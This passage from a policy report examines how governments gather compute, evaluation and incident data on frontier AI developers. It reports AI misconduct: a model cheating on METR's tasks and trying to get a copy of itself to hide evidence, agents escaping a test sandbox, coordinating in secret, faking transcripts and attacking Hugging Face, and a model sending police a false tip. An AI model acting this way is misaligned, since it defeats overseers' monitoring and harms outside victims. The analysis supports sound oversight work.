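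Inspections would work only if companies didn't know when to expect them. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version of the bill mentions "periodic" audits, which would give a smuggler time to move chips in or out. That version also gives Commerce up to a year to introduce the requirement. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's unnamed sources, but Congress had not yet passed it.

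The act would cover only chips abroad, so it wouldn't help officials check an American developer's figures for a data centre in Texas. It also wouldn't show what a chip was computing.

### The American reporting scheme

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told Commerce to collect information from developers of the most powerful models on an ongoing basis. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president influence industry for national defence. Section 705 of the act allows him to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Commerce had mostly used it for one-off surveys of industries that matter to the military, and had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994, according to LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*.

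Commerce sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* says Commerce received answers from major developers and compute providers, so it could have compared the two sets of answers.

In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent version in the Federal Register (2024). It would have required companies to report plans to use more than 10^26 operations in a training run, or to acquire a cluster of connected chips with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. The 100,000 chips in the example have a combined peak speed of exactly 10^20 operations per second, so one more chip would have put the cluster above the threshold.

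Companies would have sent Commerce a notice every quarter, covering their plans for the next six months. Commerce would have replied with questions, which they had 30 days to answer. It would have asked about:

- training, and how the company protected it from interference
- who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters), and how the company protected them from theft
- the results of safety tests, and what the company had done about them
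- anything else relevant to safety, reliability or national security

A company that no longer had anything to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row, so it couldn't have simply stopped reporting after a large run. Commerce expected no more than 15 companies to qualify and estimated that they would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the reports, which is very little work for companies of this size.

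Commerce also planned to avoid some of the paperwork that slows the FTC's larger studies by using a White House approval it already had for its industry surveys.

Critics argued that the Defense Production Act didn't allow the government to restrict AI. LawAI thought this argument was weak, partly because section 705 of the act is about gathering information. But it noted that open-ended reporting in peacetime was unusual. Congress also has to renew the act every few years, so it is a poor basis for a permanent scheme.

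No court settled the question. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce finished the rule. Because the survey answers were confidential, the public can't tell whether officials learned anything useful from them.

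Nothing comparable appears to have replaced the scheme. Trump's June 2026 order covers models based on their hacking ability, and developers take part voluntarily. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes two narrower measures. Since 19 November, Commerce has required licences for some chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply a lot of compute to companies based in China and certain other countries. A draft House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set minimum federal safety standards for powerful models.

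### Thresholds in Europe and the states

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having systemic risk unless the provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it has other reasons for concern. Providers must record their training compute and energy use in their technical documentation, so the AI Office can ask for these figures and compare them with a supplier's.

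California, New York and Illinois use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which developers their transparency laws cover, but don't appear to require those developers to publish how much compute they used. A journalist can therefore read a company's safety framework under these laws without learning its compute figure.

### Why thresholds weaken

When Commerce proposed its rule in 2024, it said that all or virtually all models then in use had needed fewer than 10^26 operations. A threshold like this gets less useful over time. As chips improve, more models cross it, including ones that no longer stand out, while better algorithms and data let developers build more capable models without reaching it.

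Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in a language model was halving about every eight months. If this continued, after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using an eighth of the compute. After about 27 months it would need less than 10^25, which is below the EU's threshold too. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from about five to fourteen months, but even at the slowest rate a fixed threshold would be out of date within a few years.

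DeepSeek's V3 used about a third of the compute needed to reach the EU's threshold. The company then used V3 to build R1, which competed with some of the best American models and caused a sharp fall in technology shares in January 2025.

Developers also use more compute than they used to for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for a model's initial training and another 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is above 10^26, but under the proposed American rule the developer could have argued that these were two separate training runs, both too small to report. California's law avoids this problem by counting reinforcement learning and other later training as part of the original run. The EU also counts training compute cumulatively.

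Neither approach covers the compute developers use to run a finished model, although a model can often solve harder problems if it works for longer or if many copies try at once. A model with a trillion parameters needs about two trillion operations to produce each token. If the 100,000 chips ran it at 10 per cent of their peak speed, they could produce five million tokens per second, enough for 100,000 agents at 50 tokens per second each. An official who looked only at training figures would miss all of this activity. Developers should therefore also report how much compute they use to run agents internally, particularly in tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

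No single threshold will work for long, because a higher one misses efficient models and a lower one covers harmless ones. Officials could update it regularly, as Commerce intended to, but it makes more sense to keep a low threshold for a short confidential report and ask detailed questions only if the report, or a test of the model, gives them a reason.

### Private reports and public totals

Texas has recently shown how much more companies will tell officials than the public. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres, and ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, sent them more than 250 questions about power, water and other matters. According to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), 95 per cent of the projects answered, expecting their individual replies to stay confidential. ERCOT then asked more than 400 projects for permission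 to publish some of those answers, and by 3 December only six had agreed.

ERCOT thought companies were worried about revealing their exact locations, so it offered to publish only the county. It won't name the projects that refuse, which removes most of the pressure to agree. However, a state utility commissioner reminded companies that they would want to look like good neighbours when the legislature met.

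The federal government plans to publish only totals. On 27 November 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual survey of every data centre with at least one megawatt of computing capacity, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). EIA expects about 1,400 responses, each taking nearly nine hours. Earlier in the year EIA (2026) tested questions in voluntary pilot surveys of 196 companies, and it told senators the pilots would help it design a mandatory survey. EIA didn't say in the November notice whether companies will have to answer.

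National totals would help grid planners and give legislators better figures than estimates from satellite images, but they wouldn't help much with checking a particular developer. EIA plans to collect the answers under a 2018 law that restricts their use to statistical purposes, so it generally couldn't pass one company's figures to an AI regulator. A regulator would need its own power to question utilities and cloud companies.

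That regulator could publish some totals too, such as how many training runs passed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in a year. It would have to be careful about publishing the exact total compute, because if only two developers were above a threshold, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's.

Publishing a ranking of developers by compute would do little to make them safer, because using a lot of compute isn't a fault and companies often boast about their largest data centres. A developer would have more reason to worry if officials announced that its report didn't match its suppliers' records. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is also a crime, so the threat of prosecution would be stronger over a false compute report than in a dispute over whether a safety test was good enough.

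### Security and trade secrets

A government database of the largest AI clusters, their locations and their security measures would be an obvious target for spies. Commerce called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, though under the proposed rule, companies would send their quarterly notices by email. Officials need to know the size, dates and location of a training run, but they could reduce the risk by having an inspector read the security plans at the company's offices without taking a copy.

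Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. A competitor could use the date of a large training run to guess when the next model will come out, and the utilisation figure would show how good the developer's engineers are. Under section 705, Commerce could not have published the answers unless the president decided that keeping them secret would harm national defence. To reveal less, developers could also report utilisation in bands, such as 30 to 40 per cent, unless their total was close to a threshold.

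Some of this information is less secret than it sounds, because chip makers, cloud companies and utilities already have parts of it and anyone can buy satellite images. But a file that combines the parts would be far more useful to a spy or competitor than any one of them.

Nvidia has a different objection to tracking chips, which is that it wants no backdoors, spyware or "kill switches" that would let somebody disable its products remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill explicitly forbids them. But the sentence it quotes only bars reading the bill as *requiring* a mechanism such as a kill switch. A chip maker could apparently still add one voluntarily, so Congress would need to ban them outright to answer the objection fully.

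## Evaluation data: comparing and verifying developers' test results

Once officials have used compute data to pick out a developer, they can examine its test results. Developers publish many of these when they release a model, but they are hard to use because each developer chooses its own tests, runs them in its own way and decides how to describe the outcome.

### What an evaluation report contains

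Most developers publish an evaluation report, or system card, when they release a major model. It usually covers the risks in the developer's safety framework one by one. The section on hacking, for example, might report that the new model solved 70 per cent of a set of exercises and the previous one solved 55 per cent. It would then describe the safeguards and conclude that the model is still below the threshold at which the developer promised extra precautions. The report may also summarise what outside testers found.

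Two developers can publish very different scores for equally capable models. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each exercise every time it tries. It will solve about 10 per cent of the exercises if the developer allows one attempt at each, but about 65 per cent if the developer allows ten attempts and counts any success, because the chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the second is closer to what an attacker who keeps trying could achieve.

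Safeguards also complicate the results. A model that refuses to discuss weapons will do badly in a test of weapons knowledge, although someone who gets round the refusals could obtain all of that knowledge. Developers therefore need to test a model with its safeguards off, to measure its abilities, and again with them on, to measure the protection. The number of attempts matters in the second test because, even if 100 attacks on the safeguards all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3 per cent. At that rate, a thousand attacks would succeed about 30 times.

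Developers also have mixed motives. A company wants customers to know that its model is excellent at finding software flaws, and it wants regulators to believe that the model wouldn't help hackers much, even though the skill is largely the same. It could give both impressions with accurate results by using an easy test for the advertisement and a hard one for the safety report.

### One model, three results

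METR, a research nonprofit, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. On 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI gave a few partners access to GPT-5.6, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

METR fits a curve to the results of such tests. In simplified form, the chance that the model completes a task is

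P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and b is how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. METR reports h, the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the value of t at which the model has an even chance of success. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. The horizon is in human working time, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it doesn't measure how long the model can run without stopping.

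GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it slipped exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same software, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| How METR scored cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
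|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and each has an argument in its favor. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the job as instructed, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, but an official worried about hacking might still want that figure, because breaking into the test software takes skill. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so this option is less neutral than it sounds. The top of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time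 work.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, but it still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and had not reached the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI itself had shared.

An official who had only the figure of 11.3 hours would have learned that GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with an older model from Anthropic. With the individual runs, the same official could have applied a different scoring rule and seen how much the answer moved. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often models cheat, so a developer could change its score without changing the model. An information demand should therefore ask for:

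- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were on
- the prompts, the tools, the time limit and the number of attempts
- the outcome of every run, including any the developer stopped early or left out
- full transcripts of a sample of runs that officials choose
- the scoring rule, and the result under at least one reasonable alternative

Even complete records have limits, because models can behave differently when they recognise that someone is testing them.

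The evaluation was also less independent than it may seem. OpenAI gave METR answers to a questionnaire, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a version of the model without its usual restrictions. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its post. METR had accepted the same terms for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says OpenAI was supposed to check only for confidential information, and that METR changed none of its conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on private information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

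### Who else can check the results

Several other bodies check developers' tests or soon will, but they see different things and can publish different amounts.

| Who checks | What they can examine | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers share voluntarily, and any that people can download | Results the institute decides to publish |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The same | Results the center decides to publish |
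| Auditors under Illinois law, from 2028 | A developer's records | A summary and a redacted report |
| External evaluators under the EU code of practice | New frontier models, with extra access | A summary, in some cases |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Developers' own summaries of risks from internal use | Nothing |

Britain set up the AI Security Institute in 2023. It can't compel a developer to hand over an unreleased model, so it relies on developers' goodwill. In May 2024 it published results for five models that it identified only by colours, so a hospital choosing a supplier could learn nothing from them. Its results can still show whether the industry is improving. In December 2025 the institute reported that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested. But defeating the safeguards against biological misuse took its experts about ten minutes for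 one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, also relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in 2024. CAISI's bluntest published comparison concerned DeepSeek, which had made no such agreement. In September 2025 it reported that a common method of getting round safeguards made DeepSeek's R1 model comply with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI could run them on its own computers without asking the company. As an American agency, CAISI had an obvious interest in a bad result for a Chinese company, but it ran the same test on American models.

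From January 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent private auditor each year. According to METR's guide to the new laws, the auditor will check whether the developer wrote, published and followed its safety framework and published the required reports. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must supply whatever the auditor reasonably needs, but can insist that the auditor read the material on the premises or make no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report online within 30 days of receiving it. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get the redacted version and can ask to see more.

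These audits will show whether a company did what it promised, but not whether its models are safe, because the law doesn't require auditors to assess safety. A developer that promises ten weak tests and runs all ten should pass. An audit would still reveal that a developer had promised a week of testing and allowed two days, which its own engineers might otherwise have to report.

Under the EU's code of practice, companies that sign it should have independent evaluators test each new frontier model, unless it is similar to, or safer than, a safe model. The companies should also test their most capable models at least every six months after that. The code says evaluators should have enough computing power and staff and, where appropriate, a version of the model with minimal safeguards. It recommends giving them at least 20 working days before release. The company must then send the AI Office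 a detailed report on the model, but it has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so customers may never see the results.

Meta has not signed the code. In guidelines quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the Commission warns companies that have not signed that they may get more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission can thus encourage companies to sign without ordering them to.

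California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that each developer sets. These summaries are useful because they can cover models that nobody outside the company is using yet, and a company can run a powerful model internally for months before it publishes a release report. However, the state's public records law doesn't cover the summaries, so outsiders can't check them. The word "any" is also a weakness, because a developer that carried out no assessment could say it had nothing to summarise, though it might then be breaking its own framework. The office mainly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, so it will need staff who can judge the quality of the summaries.

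### How much developers publish now

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on 100 indicators of openness since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. This edition is probably the latest, since Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was still reporting it in October 2026.

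The companies disclosed test results, but often without enough detail to repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues counted a test as reproducible only if the company had released its code and prompts. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

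The average score fell partly because the researchers had made the index harder. They kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and adapted the rest. Some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 30 per cent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 per cent the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

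The index came out before California's law took effect, but there is some newer evidence on how companies have responded to the laws. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, grades developers twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) found in December 2025 that their practices fell below the standard in the EU code. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached. But some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that seven outside reviewers set the grades, mostly from public documents. The grades may therefore depend as much on how well a company writes as on how well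 it tests.

A framework also sets out which tests a developer has promised to run, and developers keep revising these promises. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' frameworks. Zhu found that for 64 per cent of the important changes, someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would not have learned clearly what had changed. For 30 per cent, the account didn't mention the change even in general terms. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers were less open about these than about changes that strengthened one.

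Zhu wrote the study alone and used Anthropic's Claude for the first round of coding, though Anthropic's own framework was among the documents. Nobody else independently checked the coding. The exact percentages may therefore change, but the gap Zhu found in the law is easy to confirm. SB 53 requires a developer that revises its framework to publish the new version within 30 days and justify the changes, but not to list them. A company could honestly explain why it updated its framework without mentioning that it had dropped a test. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy with each recent revision of its main framework, which suggests that requiring one by law would add little work for companies.

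### Templates, retests and comparisons

If a law only requires developers to publish their results, they will tend to publish the flattering ones. For example, a developer might run a dangerous-capability test 20 times with slightly different prompts and get scores that average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. If it publishes only the lowest score, readers will typically see about 41. That result is real, but a competitor with similar scores that published its average would look more dangerous.

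A standard template would make developers' test results easier to compare. The EU's code of practice already includes one for describing models, the Model Documentation Form, which is supposed to work as a model card, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Officials could add a similar form for test results, with spaces for the settings, the number of runs and the average score. They could also require every developer to run a few tests in the same way. But developers will prepare for tests they know are coming, and may stop running others, so officials would need to keep some tests secret and replace the rest regularly.

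Officials also need to be able to repeat developers' tests. The EU's AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the provider's answers aren't good enough, but no American regulator appears to have comparable power over frontier developers. Officials wouldn't have to repeat every test. If a developer files 20 results and distorts four, officials who rerun five at random have a 72 per cent chance of picking at least one distorted result. But they may not recognise the distortion unless they have the same version of the model and know exactly how the developer tested it.

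Congress could give this job to government examiners. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have them test the models and inspect the developers' safety practices. Testing can show that a model has crossed a threshold and the developer has done nothing, while inspecting records can show that the developer never ran a test it had promised.

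ARI says there is no healthy market in private verifiers yet, so the government would have to do the verification alone at first. If a market developed, each developer would eventually have two verifiers for each type of risk, one that it chose and one that the government assigned. This would reduce a problem that Illinois may face, where an auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be hired again.

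Restaurants and Indonesian factories responded to ratings that anyone could understand at a glance. Government testers could similarly run the same test on several companies' models and publish the results with the companies' names. This is risky now because a developer that came last could stop sharing its models before release, so it is understandable that Britain used colours instead of names. If the law guaranteed testers access, they could publish much franker comparisons.

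### Helping attackers

Some test results would be useful to criminals. A prompt that gets round a model's safeguards works for anyone who copies it, and a list of software flaws that a model found gives attackers targets. But the score itself usually gives attackers little help, because they could find out that a model is good at hacking by trying it.

Officials can therefore give different readers different amounts of detail. The public could get the scores, the number of runs and an outline of the method. Regulators and approved evaluators could see the transcripts, and read the most dangerous material at the developer's offices. If the developer can fix a flaw, publication could wait until it has. Security researchers already handle software flaws this way, commonly giving the manufacturer 90 days to fix them.

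It also matters who decides what to remove. Under SB 53, developers make their own redactions, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*. METR thinks it is reasonable for a developer to check an outside report for secrets, but it had only an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for nothing else. A written agreement could allow the developer to remove only confidential information, set a deadline for its review, and let a government official settle disputes.

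### Discouraging tests

A developer whose tests find something alarming may have to publish the results, explain them to regulators and see them used in a lawsuit. It could avoid all this by not running the tests. This incentive not to test is a more serious objection than the one about attackers, because redaction can't address it.

Regulators can reduce the penalty for honestly reporting a bad result. OpenAI told METR about several incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI was monitoring its models and would notice something worse. It said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer problems, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Kodama and Chen note that SB 53 doesn't require developers to report deceptive behaviour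 as an incident if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

The law can also require tests. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, so a company can't avoid bad results there by not testing. SB 53 mostly holds a developer to the tests in its own framework, so a company worried about bad results has an incentive to promise fewer tests in the next version. ARI wants the federal government to set a minimum that frameworks must meet and that later revisions can't lower. Any such rule should also cover how developers contain their tests, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

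## Incident data: fast reporting, candour and independent investigation

Developers and officials can prepare for a planned test, but they do not choose when an agent breaks out of one. In 2026, agents from several companies got into other organisations' systems, and some of those organisations did not find out until weeks or months later. Most laws on reporting AI incidents either did not cover these cases or had not yet taken effect.

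### What an incident report is for

When an AI agent breaks into an organisation, the organisation needs to know within hours which passwords the agent took so that it can change them. It can do that without knowing why the agent took them.

Other developers need to know what caused an incident so that they can check their own systems for the same fault. They need an honest account that includes the alarms staff ignored and the shortcuts staff took. The account can wait several weeks, and it will be more accurate if investigators have that time.

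A prosecutor or a victim seeking compensation needs evidence that will stand up in court when the developer challenges it, and getting that evidence can take years.

Asking for all of this in one document works badly. If an engineer's frank account of a mistake goes to the attorney general, the company's lawyers will want to rewrite it first, which will delay the warning to the victim.

### Deadlines and recipients

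METR's summary of the American and European rules gives these deadlines, which in California run from the day the developer discovers the incident:

| Rule | Incident | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
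| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| All three state laws | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An authority that can respond, such as the police |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
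| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |

Companies that signed the EU code must also send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must give the root cause and describe their response. The code therefore separates the quick warning from the explanation. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary.

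The public will see very little of these incident reports. California exempts them from its public records law, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services will give the legislature and governor an annual summary that combines the incidents and leaves out names. O'Melveny notes that members of the public can also report incidents to the office, so it doesn't have to rely on developers alone. For example, a company hacked by an AI agent could report the incident directly.

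California could also end up with no reports. Under a provision of SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces, the office can let developers instead follow a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, even one that doesn't require them to report to California.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but people at OpenAI had been seeing related problems since May. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's own technical report:

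| Date in 2026 | Who found out | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team inside OpenAI | Agents in training were leaving each other messages and getting onto the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Agents in a hacking test were scanning the research network |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Agents had administrator control of a server that supplied them with software |
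| 16 July | The public | An AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, though nobody had said whose |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The agents were probably OpenAI's |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's models had carried out the attack |
| 26 August | The public | OpenAI had missed earlier warnings, and hundreds of agents had worked together |

OpenAI's staff treated the early signs as separate problems. On 27 June the on-call responders traced the scanning to the hacking test and advised that nobody needed to stop it. After the alert on 5 July, others took the server offline, and the next day they reported the flaw to the company that makes its software. But the incident response leads didn't yet understand that agents had been organising through a shared message board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

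If OpenAI had been required to report the compromise it found on 5 July within 72 hours, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face. An official would probably not have read it and intervened in time. The report would more likely have helped by prompting somebody at OpenAI, while writing it, to ask whether anything similar had happened before.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without OpenAI's help. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's own network led it to investigate, and its staff found Hugging Face passwords and other credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the attack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server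 in its records. Neither company could easily have connected the attack to OpenAI's agents on its own. This is a good reason to require developers to contact victims directly instead of only filing a form with a state agency.

OpenAI's first public account needed correcting. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) called one of the two models "pre-release", but a week later the company said it was a research prototype it had never meant to release. The first account also said the agents were trying to get the answers to their test. Outside investigators later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked in order to fool it. Early reports are bound to contain such mistakes. Companies should be free to correct them, and officials shouldn't use a first report to decide what caused an incident.

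### The August investigations

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two people from METR and one from Redwood had spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

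The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Some agents had also worked out how to fake parts of their own transcripts, and the investigators found small fakes in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. This makes the developer's logs less reliable for investigating an incident, and the victim's logs more valuable.

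OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and did not examine the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public, though the investigators say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. According to Mission Local, the investigators agreed not to assess whether the company had acted properly on what it knew.

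The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but mostly has to rely on OpenAI's own explanation of why its staff let them continue. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. A developer deciding whether its own staff would have done better needs to know more, such as whether the on-call staff on 27 June lacked the authority to stop the test or thought the behaviour was normal.

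### Did OpenAI have to report the attack?

A California official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena had explained in July why it might not. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, at least an injury. The fourth requires that a model use deception against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows the risk of catastrophe is materially higher.

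KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, as not covering this test, because OpenAI designed it to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke deception. Their reading fits the wording better. Deception was hard to judge in July, but the fake transcripts that came to light in August are fairly good evidence of it, even though the agents meant to fool the scoring software and not a person. The last condition remains the hardest to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

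New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws might not cover a repeat of the attack either. A 72-hour deadline doesn't help if a company doesn't have to report the incident. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

European law probably did require a report. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the attack was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Act's exemption for models not yet on the market could cover the model mainly responsible, which was never for sale. However, OpenAI had already begun releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and had an agent that ran code on a Hugging Face server, although the version in the test had fewer safeguards.

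Officials said OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their incidents before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If OpenAI's five days under the code began on 20 July, it warned the Commission in time. It is less clear whether it also filed a formal report on the attack by 25 July.

In May, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, outside researchers discovered it, and the company later filed a formal report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But OpenAI filed no report about another incident, known as "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). This may not have been a violation, because the AI Act doesn't say clearly how serious an incident has to be before a company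 must report it. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes incidents involving general-purpose models. Until the Commission fills this gap, each company will decide for itself which incidents are serious enough to report.

### A health portal, visa forms and a homicide tip

In June an AI agent got access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until 10 September, at least ten weeks later. Australia has no equivalent of SB 53. Its privacy law makes organisations report serious breaches of the personal information they hold, so if the agent saw any patients' records, the duty to report would fall on the government, which could not report the breach until it learned of it.

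The clearest record of a delay comes from Philadelphia. On 18 July, during an automated test on randomly selected websites, one of Anthropic's models sent the city's police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. A spam filter caught the message before any detective saw it. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

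The police learned of the incident after 81 days, and Anthropic itself didn't know about it for the first 72. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have let the company wait until 1 October to tell the police, only six days earlier than it did. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident doesn't help while nobody has noticed it, so a law also has to require monitoring. In this case, Anthropic could have searched the test's records for any form the model had submitted.

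Anthropic's agents also sent the State Department 20 visa applications, which officials never processed because all were incomplete. No reporting duty in the table clearly covered the applications or the tip, since they hurt nobody and did little damage. Anthropic announced both on 9 October, the same day the White House told developers to notify the organisations affected by such incidents.

### Why a company might keep quiet

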